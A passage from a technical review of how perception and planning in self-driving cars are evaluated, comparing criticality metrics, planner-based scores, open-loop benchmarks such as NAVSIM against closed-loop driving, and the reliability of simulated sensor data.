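Another way to judge an error is by time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car at 50 km/h that is 30 metres from a stationary vehicle has about 2.2 seconds. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that time to collision does not distinguish between a real vehicle that the detector missed and a false one. A missed vehicle may force the car to brake hard later, while a false one makes it brake unnecessarily.

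They therefore calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For a stationary object at distance *R*, a car at speed *v* with a reaction time *t* needs a deceleration of:

*a* = *v*² / (2 × (*R* − *v* × *t*))

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car in the example needs to brake at about 3.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but not emergency braking. For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues take the highest braking required while the detector misses it. For a false object, they multiply the average required braking by the time the object lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose for no reason. In one nuScenes scene, a false object about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds. It never required hard braking, but the car would have lost 7.2 metres per second, or 26 km/h.

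Measuring errors by how much they slow the car can reverse a ranking based on the number of errors. CenterPoint, a lidar detector, produced 40,172 false car detections on the nuScenes validation set, compared with 36,239 for an older system, AB3DMOT. But AB3DMOT's false detections required more braking on average, and their total loss of speed was about 50% greater.

Depending on the system, dataset and type of error, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for danger. Their method overstates danger in many of the remaining cases. It checks whether a collision is physically possible before scoring an error, but ignores lanes and road edges. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical in nuScenes were not in the self-driving car's path, and half of those were more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check kept only 2% of the missed objects, but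 could overlook collisions that depend on a later manoeuvre. Kaul and colleagues recommend the scores for finding errors worth examining, not as a substitute for closed-loop tests.

Other recent proposals combine similar ideas. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects and compares the corners of boxes instead of their centres. *EPSM* (2025) merges object and lane errors into one number between 0 and 1. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025, first presented in 2020) penalises a detector for missing objects in zones where a collision is possible. The last two papers warn that a good score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

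### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Testers can avoid choosing weights by hand by running a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measuring how much the plan changes. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) does this with a neural planner trained on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. The planner uses a map and the objects seen over the past two seconds to estimate where the car will be at 16 moments over the next four seconds. For each moment, it gives a probability to every 30-centimetre square around the car.

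Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

PKL = Σ over moments Σ over squares *P* × ln(*P* / *Q*)

*P* is the probability of a square when the planner uses the true objects, and *Q* is its probability when the planner uses the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0. Testers usually report the mean or median score over a dataset, as *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains.

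In a simplified example, the car has only two possible places at one future moment, "further along the road" and "stopped". Given the true objects, the planner assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

- If the detector reports a false car straight ahead, the probabilities might change to 0.2 and 0.8. The PKL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15.
- If it reports a false car in a car park beside the road, they might change to 0.88 and 0.12. The PKL is then about 0.002.

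Average precision treats both cases as one false detection with the same confidence.

Philion and colleagues found that PKL behaves on real scenes as this example suggests. Removing the nearest or fastest vehicles from the detections raised PKL sharply but hardly changed NDS. They also showed people pairs of flawed detections for the same scene, chosen so that PKL and NDS gave opposite rankings of which was more dangerous. People's choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. These responses reflect how dangerous an error looks, and comments from participants suggest that some misunderstood the task.

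One weakness of PKL is that it depends on a planner whose most likely position for the car was wrong by 1.27 metres on average, even with the true objects. The planner is also not given the car's destination, so Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, note that it may not be able to determine whether to turn left or right at an intersection. They calculated PKL for every detector submitted to the nuScenes competition. The rank correlation between PKL and mAP was 0.93 across all submissions, but only 0.47 among detectors with an mAP above 0.45. When a developer has to choose between several good detectors, at least one of the two scores must therefore often be misleading.

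PKL also improved at night, when detection got worse:

| Detector | mAP, all scenes | mAP, night | PKL, all scenes | PKL, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah (lidar) | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Megvii (lidar) | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| MonoDIS (camera) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.79 | 1.22 |

A lower PKL is better. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects on the road, especially pedestrians. A developer who compared only PKL might conclude that MonoDIS is safer at night, although its mAP fell by almost three quarters.

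Li and Yang object that a large change in the car's plan can be harmless, while a small one can be fatal. For example, a car that swerves widely around a cone that isn't there hits nothing. But if the detector places a real cone slightly to one side of its true position, the car may change course only a little and hit it.

They propose to measure an error by how much it changes the planner's preference between its options. In one of their examples, a car two metres wide approaches a cone that is 2 to 3 metres to the left of the car's centre line. Driving on has a value of 0 if the car misses the cone and −10 if it hits it, and braking hard has a value of −5. With the true position, driving on is better by 5. If the detector places the cone 0 to 1 metre to the left, braking is better by 5, so the error matters. Placing the cone 2 to 3 metres to the right would be a larger error in metres,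 but driving on would still be better by 5. Schreier and colleagues point out that this method needs a planner with explicit values for its options, which neural planners such as PlanT do not have.

Schreier and colleagues' experiment also counts against planner-based scores, although they did not test PKL itself. They measured the distance between the path PlanT planned from the true objects and the path it planned from the detected ones. On average, this distance predicted both the Driving Score and collisions less well than average precision did, even though PlanT also drove the car, which should have given the planner-based scores an advantage. Philion and colleagues regard it as a strength that PKL penalises wrong headings more strongly than NDS does, but in Schreier and colleagues' experiment, giving credit for correct headings made average precision a worse predictor of driving. Schreier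 and colleagues advise against relying on planner-based scores alone.

### Putting measured errors into a simulator

Instead of looking for a better score, a tester can simulate driving with the detector's typical mistakes. A perception error model takes the list of true objects from a simulator and adds errors like those of a real perception system. The planner uses this altered list to drive the simulated car in a closed loop, so the simulator does not have to produce camera images or lidar scans. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed the method because realistic sensor simulation needs too much computing to run in real time with a complete driving system.

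Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built such models from real recordings:

1. They replayed the 1,000 nuScenes scenes through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and compared its output with the labels.
2. They divided the area around the car into sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 metres deep, and divided each of these cells into four levels of visibility.
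3. For each combination, they estimated how likely the software was to detect an object, given whether it had detected it a moment earlier. This reproduces the tendency of misses to come together.
4. They also estimated the typical error in the distance and direction of detected objects.
5. In the simulator, the model used these figures to decide at each step whether to report an object and where to place it.

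They made one model for a front camera, one for lidar and one for camera, lidar and radar combined. Apollo's planner then drove through three situations 500 times with each model. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within a metre of a pedestrian or another vehicle, which the researchers consider as serious as a collision.

| Situation | Front camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
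|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A slower car is ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two, but it failed because it placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the planner did not predict a collision. Piazzoni and colleagues counted a detection as correct if it was within 10 metres of the real object, so the detection rate could be high despite large position errors. The camera model did better with both hazards present because the slower car ahead made the planner drive more slowly.

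The model in this kind of closed-loop test alters only objects that exist, so it never produces a false one. It also leaves out wrong classes, wrong sizes and the effect of weather. It treats each object independently, whereas low sun could hide two pedestrians from a real camera at the same time.

Because the perception network itself does not run in the simulator, developers must measure its errors again for every new version and can't learn how it would respond to a scene unlike those in the recordings. Piazzoni and colleagues state that a model of these errors is valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system, and that checking this for a model built from real data requires physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier but less convincing. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) gives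 a reason to doubt such comparisons. It trained several substitutes for a detector, and they seemed to fit the training data about equally well, but the planner drove noticeably differently with each one.

### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

Security researchers have designed printed patterns that make a detector miss a stop sign or a pedestrian, and have usually measured success as the share of images in which the detector misses the object. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such attacks would make the whole car break the law or hit someone.

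Researchers filmed altered stop signs on a real road and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. A simulator then deleted detections at the same rates while a complete driving stack, with a tracker, a planner and speed control, approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. Five published attacks made the detectors miss the sign about 45% of the time on average, and the most effective attack did so 71% of the time. The car stopped properly in all 150 runs. The misses were mostly at long range, and the tracker had found the sign before the car had to brake.

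The effect of an attack on driving depends on the situation. When Wang and colleagues changed the tracker's settings and used gentler braking, one of the same attacks made the car run the stop sign in up to half of the runs, but it never did so with harder braking. An older attack on pedestrian detection caused collisions in 47% of runs on average. Wang and colleagues then designed attacks that took the whole driving system into account. These increased the share of missed detections by only about a third, but the rate of stop-sign violations by about 70 percentage points.

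The simulated car may also have had an easier task than a real one. The simulator deleted detections at random in each frame, so misses at a given distance were independent of one another. In a real car, a detector that misses an altered sign in one frame will often miss it in the next, so the tracker would have longer gaps to bridge.

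## Can open-loop scores rank models that turn images into driving plans?

Detection scores need a list of objects, which an end-to-end model may not produce, so testers have to judge its perception by the path it plans. If the model plans to drive through a cyclist, it may not have seen the cyclist. If it plans to stop, it may have seen the cyclist, but it may also be copying the car in front or continuing to brake because its own car was already braking. Some end-to-end models, such as SparseDrive, also output boxes, but Guan and colleagues treat perception in these models as relevant only when it supports planning.

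### Distance from the human driver's path

The oldest way to score a plan is to measure how far it is from what the human driver did. If a plan consists of *n* future positions, the average displacement error is:

ADE = (1/*n*) × Σ distance(*p*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the planned position at the *i*th moment and *h*ᵢ is the human-driven car's position at that moment. Many papers call this the L2 error.

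Suppose a person drives down a straight road at 10 metres a second, with the right side of the car one metre from the edge. One model plans to stay in the lane at 9 metres a second. Another plans to keep the human's speed but drift right by 30 centimetres a second, and leaves the road within four seconds. If positions are compared every half-second over those four seconds, the drifting plan scores better, with an average error of 0.68 metres against 2.25 metres for the slower plan.

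Displacement error also ignores how the car gets from one position to the next. Yang and colleagues note that two plans can be equally far from the human's path even if one brakes and accelerates hard for no reason. According to *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), a plan can score well even when its positions are hard for the car's controller to follow.

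The strongest evidence against ranking models by open-loop scores is that a model can get a low displacement error without seeing the road. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) presents a small network that receives no camera or lidar data, only information about the car's own motion, such as its speed and past path. Its average error on nuScenes was about 20% lower than that of models that used perception. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a similar network still scored near the top without the past path, using only the ego status (the car's current speed and acceleration and a driving command).

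The result makes sense because nuScenes contains many simple stretches of road, where a car travelling steadily at 10 metres a second will usually be 10 metres further on a second later. A network that has learned only to continue at the current speed will be right most of the time, but it will not brake for a cyclist who pulls out.

nuPlan, the planner benchmark that also has closed-loop modes, showed a similar weakness in planners that work from maps and object positions instead of images. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, describe one planner, PDM-Open, that got a high open-loop score by following the centre line of a lane and largely ignoring moving traffic. In the 2023 nuPlan challenge, the method with the best open-loop score drove poorly in the closed loop, as Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, recount.

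### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, replaced displacement error with a short simulation. Its designers started from recorded drives and removed the scenes in which a car could simply have continued at constant speed. The test of each remaining scene has four steps:

1. The model receives real sensor data from one moment, along with the car's speed, its acceleration and a command such as "turn left".
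2. It outputs a path for the next four seconds.
3. A simulated controller steers a simplified model of a car along this path, while the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording.
4. A program scores what happened.

The model plans only once, so NAVSIM is an open-loop test even though it contains a simulation. Its score is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

PDMS = no collision × stays on road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

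The first two terms are penalties. "No collision" is 0 if the car causes a collision, or 0.5 if it hits a static object, and "stays on road" is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Time to collision and comfort measure whether the car kept a safe margin and moved smoothly. Progress is the distance covered relative to that of a rule-based reference planner. In the example above, the slower plan would score (5 + 2 + 4.5)/12, or 0.96, if its progress were 0.9, and the drifting plan would score 0.

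Papers usually multiply PDMS by 100. On that scale, the human drivers in the recordings score 94.8, a car that keeps its speed and direction scores 20.7, and a small network given only the ego status scores 66.4. Using only the ego status is much less effective here than on nuScenes.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tries to include the effect of a model's own mistakes, which open-loop scores generally overlook. In its method, which became NAVSIM v2, the model first plans from the recorded images as before. It then plans again from artificial images that show the scene from other positions the car might plausibly have reached, rendered in advance from a three-dimensional reconstruction. The other vehicles now respond to the car, and the score adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. The model loses no points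 for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in that scene.

Like the side cameras in Codevilla and colleagues' steering experiment, the extra views test whether a model can recover from a position the human driver was never in. But as *LaWanle* (2026) points out, the model never sees a view that its own plan produced. Löwens and colleagues add that the artificial starting points are all lawful positions, so the test does not reproduce the situations a car gets into after several mistakes in a row.

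### A high score without seeing the traffic

Löwens and colleagues then tested how much of a NAVSIM score depends on perceiving the current scene. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a leading camera-based model, with stored data from earlier drives past the same place. This "memory" contains the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not the current cars, pedestrians or traffic-light colours. They retrained the planner to use it and compared three versions of the model.

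| Test | Loop | Cameras | Memory only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 | Open | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM v2 | Open, with extra views | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, 14 NAVSIM scenes | Open | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, the same scenes | Closed | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine with added road users | Closed | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | Closed | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

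(Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable with each other.)

When the model could no longer see the traffic, its score fell by less than three points on both versions of NAVSIM and by 16 to 26 points in the closed-loop tests in the table.

The ego status explains much of this. If the human driver has already begun to brake for a red light, the car's acceleration shows it, and the memory contains the stop line ahead. The model then only has to keep braking for four seconds. It also drove more slowly than the camera version where traffic is usually dense, which helped it avoid collisions and lowered only its progress. In a closed loop, the model has the human driver's speed and acceleration only at the first step. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, the car starts from a standstill, so even the first step lacks this clue.

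The experiment shows that noticing traffic adds little to a camera-based model's NAVSIM score, not that such models ignore traffic. UniAD, an older model that does use cameras, scores 83.4 on NAVSIM v1, below the memory-only version. On Bench2Drive, UniAD scores higher, with 45.8 against 34.7.

Running a model in a closed loop does not guarantee a better test of perception. On HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator, the memory version scored 32.2 and the camera version 36.4, even though some drives lasted almost a minute. The scenes came from only 12 mostly straight routes, where a car seldom has to react to other road users.

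### Comparing NAVSIM with closed-loop driving

Wang and colleagues at Bosch measured how well NAVSIM scores predict the Driving Score on Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes with 44 types of scenario, such as another car cutting in, and other road users react to the tested car. The Driving Score is multiplied by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, among other penalties. The researchers collected published results for 15 methods instead of running models themselves, and found eight with complete scores on both benchmarks.

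| Method | PDMS | Progress | No collision | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

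The rank correlation between PDMS and Driving Score was 0.90, where 1 means both rank the methods in the same order. It was 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for the collision term. For displacement error, the researchers compared a partly different set of seven methods and found no significant correlation with Driving Score. They report −0.36, but the values in their table give about −0.14. Either figure would indicate a weak relationship in the expected direction, and it depends on one old method, TCP, which had by far the largest error and drove worst. Without TCP, the correlation is about +0.37, so methods with larger errors tended to drive better.

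PDMS is clearly better than displacement error, but its correlation of 0.90 probably overstates how well it ranks models. With only eight methods, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the weaker methods, and the rank correlation among the five with the highest PDMS is 0.6. Two scores for detectors likewise agreed well overall but much less among the best detectors.

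Löwens and colleagues list scores on both benchmarks for three further models, ReCogDrive, AutoVLA and DrivoR. Adding them also lowers the rank correlation, from 0.90 to 0.51. DrivoR causes most of the drop, since it has the highest PDMS of the eleven models and the third-lowest Driving Score. Without it, the correlation is 0.78. DrivoR's developers had not tested it on Bench2Drive, so Löwens and colleagues built that version themselves, and it may be weaker than it could be. Wang and colleagues had also restricted their sample to methods with the same configuration on both benchmarks, and the three added models may not meet that condition.

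All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, which leaves almost nothing to rank them by. Its weak correlation therefore does not mean that avoiding collisions matters little. With so few methods, the difference between 0.45 and 0.83 could also be due to chance.

SafeDrive, the main exception, has the best collision score but only the fifth-best Driving Score. The researchers attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful too, because they also state that these Driving Scores follow Bench2Drive's own rules, under which slow driving is reported separately and the time limit is relaxed.

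Both benchmarks only approximate real driving. Bench2Drive uses images from a game engine, so a model can do badly there because the images look unfamiliar. It also has its own training data, so a method's two scores normally come from two separately trained networks. The study therefore compares designs, whereas a developer usually wants to know whether a particular network will drive well. Repeated runs of one model on Bench2Drive can also differ by about five points, enough to reverse the order of some adjacent methods in the table.

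### Comparing versions of one model

Open-loop scores may rank models better within one family. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 technical report in which Waymo researchers trained networks of the same design to forecast traffic and plan, using increasing amounts of data and computing. The open-loop loss (the error that training minimises) and the rate of closed-loop failures both followed a power law of the form *a* × *C*ᵇ + *K*, where *C* is the amount of computing and *K* is a floor that more computing does not remove. The relationship did not hold between different designs.

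This supports using open-loop tests to decide whether more data has helped, provided nothing else has changed. It is less clear that the result holds for models that start from images. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite two other studies of data and computing in end-to-end driving and conclude that predictable open-loop gains did not transfer reliably to the closed loop.

Open-loop and closed-loop results can also disagree within one model family if developers change the training method, as in comma.ai's comparison of three versions of one network. This matters more now that developers use PDMS as a training reward. *Beyond the Benchmark* describes such a case at Toyota, where researchers trained an existing model to imitate human driving from a new city, then trained it further on a PDMS-like score. The open-loop score rose from 0.784 to 0.809, but the closed-loop pass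 rate fell from 84.4% to 78.1% and the collision rate rose from 7.8% to 12.2%.

The cause was a small error at the start of each plan, where the model tended to set a speed about 0.7 metres a second above the car's current speed. This hardly affects the score of a single four-second plan. When the researchers made the first part of a human driver's path 1 metre a second faster, the score changed by less than 0.001. But in the closed loop, the car followed only the first half-second of each plan before the model planned again from the new, higher speed. Seven repetitions would add almost 5 metres a second if nothing in the scene made the model slow down.

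The closed-loop test had only 90 events, so the fall in the pass rate amounts to about six events. Half of the 90 were chosen because the original model had failed them in the open-loop test. When the researchers repeated the training on NAVSIM data, the open-loop score rose from 0.862 to 0.880 and the closed-loop score rose from 88.3% to 89.6%. Training on the open-loop score therefore does not always make driving worse, but the researchers could not tell from that score when it had.

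Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, found two more ways for PDMS and driving to come apart:

- PDMS gives no weight to the direction of travel. The researchers built 42 pairs of plans that were almost identical except that one drove on the wrong side, for 8.8 metres on average. The mean difference in score was about 0.00002. NAVSIM v2 does count the direction.
- The benefit of training can depend on how the simulator carries out a plan. In a closed loop, the researchers compared a controller that follows the plan approximately with a simulator that puts the car exactly where the plan says. Three of five models improved after optimisation with the controller and got worse without it. One of them, Qwen-Drive, gained 0.136 in the first case and lost 0.388 in the second.

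The controller smooths jerky plans before the car moves, so a model can produce worse plans without losing points. The researchers could not establish how much of the reversal this smoothing explains. When they carried out one fixed plan both ways, Qwen-Drive's score differed by only 0.005, so most of the difference came from repeated planning.

### Changed images or the wrong objective?

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names two causes of the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. The images in the closed loop differ from those in training, and training on recordings gives a model no feedback about the consequences of its plans.

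Zhao and colleagues measured both causes with models trained on NAVSIM. To test the effect of images, they kept the car's movement fixed and replaced the real camera images with simulated ones. The plans got much worse, but adding a small network that converted the model's internal representation of the simulated images into the form it used for real ones recovered most of the loss. The larger part of the gap remained because the models had learned to produce a good four-second path, while a driving car follows only the start of each path before it needs a new one. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores dropped sharply once a drive lasted longer than the plan.

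They then changed how the models choose among their candidate plans, without retraining the models. The new method rates each candidate only over the period it covers, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. Together with the image correction, this raised the closed-loop scores of three models by 17 to 22 points in traffic that reacts to the car. The models could already produce better plans than the ones they had been choosing.

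Perception may still contribute substantially to the gap, because Zhao and colleagues' "changed images" are pictures from a different simulator. A car's cameras also deliver unfamiliar views when it drifts towards the kerb, but the study attributes errors that build up in this way to the wrong objective. Repairing the images therefore does not show that a model can perceive its surroundings well after its own mistakes have taken the car off course.

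*Beyond the Benchmark* comes closer to testing this, though only over a few seconds. It trained the same model in three ways, varying what was updated after each planning step. The model passed 78.1% of the closed-loop tests when training updated nothing and scored whole plans. It passed 95.2% when training updated the car's speed and position but kept the recorded images, and 93.0% when training also generated new images. In four seconds, the car moves too little from the recorded path for the images to change much, but they would change more on longer drives.

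The middle option could also serve as a quick test, since it needs only recorded images and takes about 0.9 seconds per run, compared with 17 seconds when a program has to generate the video. The researchers checked it on events in which two versions of the model had different closed-loop outcomes. It gave the better version the higher score in about 70% of them, whereas the ordinary open-loop score did so in less than half.

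## How far can perception results from a simulator be trusted?

In a simulated closed-loop test, a program generates every camera image and lidar scan, and their quality can change the result. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, end-to-end models planned much worse with simulated camera images than with real ones from the same drive.

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways the reality gap can mislead a tester. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence. For example, if every simulated pedestrian wears bright clothes, a detector may find all of them and later miss a person in a dark coat at dusk. A simulator can also create false alarms, when a network fails only because of something artificial, such as a road texture absent from its training data. Engineers then spend time on a fault that the real car does not have. False confidence is more dangerous because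 the real fault stays in the car.

### How simulators produce sensor data

Some simulators, including CARLA, use a graphics engine, the technology behind video games, to draw each image from a model of the scene that people have built. The model contains the shapes and surfaces of the road, buildings and vehicles, the light sources, and the properties of the camera. For lidar, the program follows simulated laser pulses to the first surface they hit. The virtual car can go anywhere in the scene.

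Simulated scenes built by designers lack the variety of real streets. Designers can build only so many pedestrians and vehicles, and they may leave out the dirt, worn markings and odd reflections found outside. Lidar is also hard to simulate, because the strength of the returning light depends on the surface, and rain or spray makes some points disappear.

*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) narrowed part of this gap by putting real traffic into a graphics engine. The researchers selected 800 short scenarios from 100 hours of roadside-camera video from 15 intersections in Beijing. They rebuilt the intersections in CARLA from maps and from satellite and street-view pictures, and made simulated vehicles follow the recorded paths. Detection and tracking software extracted those paths from the video, so its mistakes can end up in the test. The researchers also chose not to have other road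 users react to the car under test, because existing models of reactive traffic can behave erratically at busy intersections.

Neural reconstruction instead starts from a recorded drive. In a common version, 3D Gaussian splatting, a program represents the street as a very large number of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. It adjusts them until the images it renders from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. It can then render the street, including its real dirt and signs, from nearby positions.

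A simulator that renders new views from recorded camera images becomes unreliable when the simulated car goes too far from the recorded path. If the recording car never photographed the far side of a parked van, the program has no information about that side or about what stood behind it, and may render a blur or a hole. The same problem arises if a tester moves a recorded vehicle and exposes a side the cameras never captured. The images are therefore least reliable after a network's mistakes have taken the car off course, which is the situation a closed-loop test is meant to examine.

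AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses neural reconstruction. It renders camera views from real recordings by Gaussian splatting, according to Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*. In 2026, NVIDIA worked with the research group KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab to run a public AlpaSim challenge for end-to-end models. Under the rules described in KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), each model drives in a closed loop, has to fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds. The score penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress.

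The challenge has two tracks, one based on 1,700 hours of NVIDIA's driving data and the other on 120 hours from nuPlan. Thousands of private scenes from ten countries are used to test whether a model can drive in unfamiliar recorded places. Unlike NAVSIM v2, AlpaSim renders the views that result from the model's own driving. But the challenge compares models only with one another, so checking whether its ranking holds on the road would require running the same models in a real car.

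*Instant NuRec*, a faster reconstruction method that works with AlpaSim, does include a comparison with real driving, but only of images. *Instant NuRec* (2026) reports that it rebuilds a scene of 10 to 20 seconds in about 1.5 seconds. Its images scored 28.26 decibels on the Waymo Open Dataset, 2.01 more than the strongest alternative. The measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for colour values from 0 to 255 is:

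PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error)

A PSNR of 28.26 decibels corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 10 out of 255. PSNR averages the error over the whole image, so a small object hardly affects it. If the reconstruction leaves out a distant pedestrian who fills 10 by 30 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, and each of those pixels is wrong by 100, the PSNR falls by only about 0.06 decibels, although the most important object in the image is missing. PSNR also requires a recorded image to compare with each rendered one, so it cannot be measured for places where no camera has been.

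Generative world models, like the one comma.ai used to train a steering network, learn from large amounts of driving video and do not need a recording of each scene they simulate. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* recommends them for varying weather and light and for creating rare situations.

A world model generates images without keeping a fixed list of the objects in them. A cyclist may change shape from one image to the next, or pass behind a van and never reappear. If a detector then fails to report the cyclist, the tester has to decide whether the detector missed a cyclist or the world model generated something that no longer looked like one. Each new image also builds on earlier ones, so errors can accumulate over a long drive.

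Any learned simulator needs to do more than match a recording, because the car under test may leave the recorded path. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest also checking new viewpoints, the reactions of other road users, consistency over time, and agreement between sensors. These checks should use data that neither the simulator nor the driving network was trained on.

### Do networks make the same errors on simulated and real images?

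Testers can measure how artificial images affect a network by comparing its errors on real and simulated images. Ul Haq and colleagues did this for their three steering networks before they compared offline and online tests. They limited the PreScan simulator to conditions that appear in their real test recording, such as sunny weather, and generated 100 random scenarios. For each scenario, they searched the 5,614 real images for the sequence with the most similar steering angles. They kept the pair if the angles differed by at most 2.5 degrees on average, which left 92 pairs.

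Steering angles in this dataset run from −1 to 1, where 1.0 equals 25 degrees. The table gives the average difference between a network's error on the simulated images and its error on the matching real ones.

| Network | Average difference in error | In degrees | Scenarios with a difference of at most 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.027 | 0.7 | 95.6% |
| Komanda | 0.023 | 0.6 | 96.7% |
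| Chauffeur | 0.080 | 2.0 | 66.3% |

Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. But they count results as consistent when the errors on real and simulated images differ by up to 2.5 degrees, which is generous. Autumn's average error on the real test images was only about 0.9 degrees, so its error could almost quadruple on simulated images and the results would still count as consistent.

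In every scenario where Chauffeur exceeded the limit, its error was larger on the simulated images than on the real ones, which makes these cases false alarms. In several of them its error was above 5 degrees, while the other two networks stayed below 2.5 degrees on the same images. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur had become too dependent on the texture of real images, whereas Autumn first converts the images into a map of how things move between them. Whether a simulator is realistic enough can therefore depend on the network being tested.

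Ul Haq and colleagues note that this weakness on simulated images also made Chauffeur more likely to fail both the offline and online tests.

The matching method can pair two roads that need the same steering angle but look quite different, for example because one has a shadow across its lane markings. The difference in error then comes partly from the scene and partly from the simulator's style. To try to avoid this, Stocco and colleagues drove their radio-controlled car around its track 31 times and collected 7,906 real images. They then used CycleGAN, a network that converts images from one style to another, to redraw each one in the simulator's style.

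They then ran steering networks on both versions of each drive and tested whether the two sets of errors could have come from the same distribution. A test that finds no significant difference means little if it had too few images to detect one. The last column shows how many results had a statistical power below the usual minimum of 80%.

| Network | Trained on | Drives with no significant difference | Of these, drives with low statistical power |
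|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Simulated images | 26 of 31 | 16 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated images | 21 of 31 | 10 |
| Autumn | Real images | 17 of 31 | 4 |
| Chauffeur | Real images | 24 of 31 | 24 |

The size of the differences is better evidence, and it was negligible or small in all but one of the 124 comparisons. When the researchers applied the original matching method to 31 of the original sequences, the errors differed significantly in 30 of them for Autumn and 24 for Chauffeur. However, only 39% of the drives met the original 2.5-degree limit for the Autumn network trained on real images, which is hard to reconcile with the small differences in the statistical tests.

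A translated image keeps the layout of the real image, so the experiment measures only how much the simulator's visual style affects a steering network. A scene built in a simulator can also have different shadows or a different road shape from the real scene, or lack some of its objects.

### A model car and its virtual copy

A network can have similar errors on real and simulated images and still drive a real car differently from a simulated one. In *Mind the Gap!*, the same three researchers compared complete drives of the radio-controlled car with drives of its virtual copy. They rebuilt the 11-metre track in the simulator from a photograph and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real one. They trained three designs of steering network, each once on simulated laps and once on real laps. All six networks could complete 50 laps without leaving the track.

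In this normal driving, the steering angles of the simulated and physical cars were statistically indistinguishable, but their positions on the track were not. The physical car followed a less smooth path, which the researchers suggest is because real images are noisier and a real car takes time to respond to a command. If they had compared only the steering angles, they would have concluded that the simulator reproduced the driving well.

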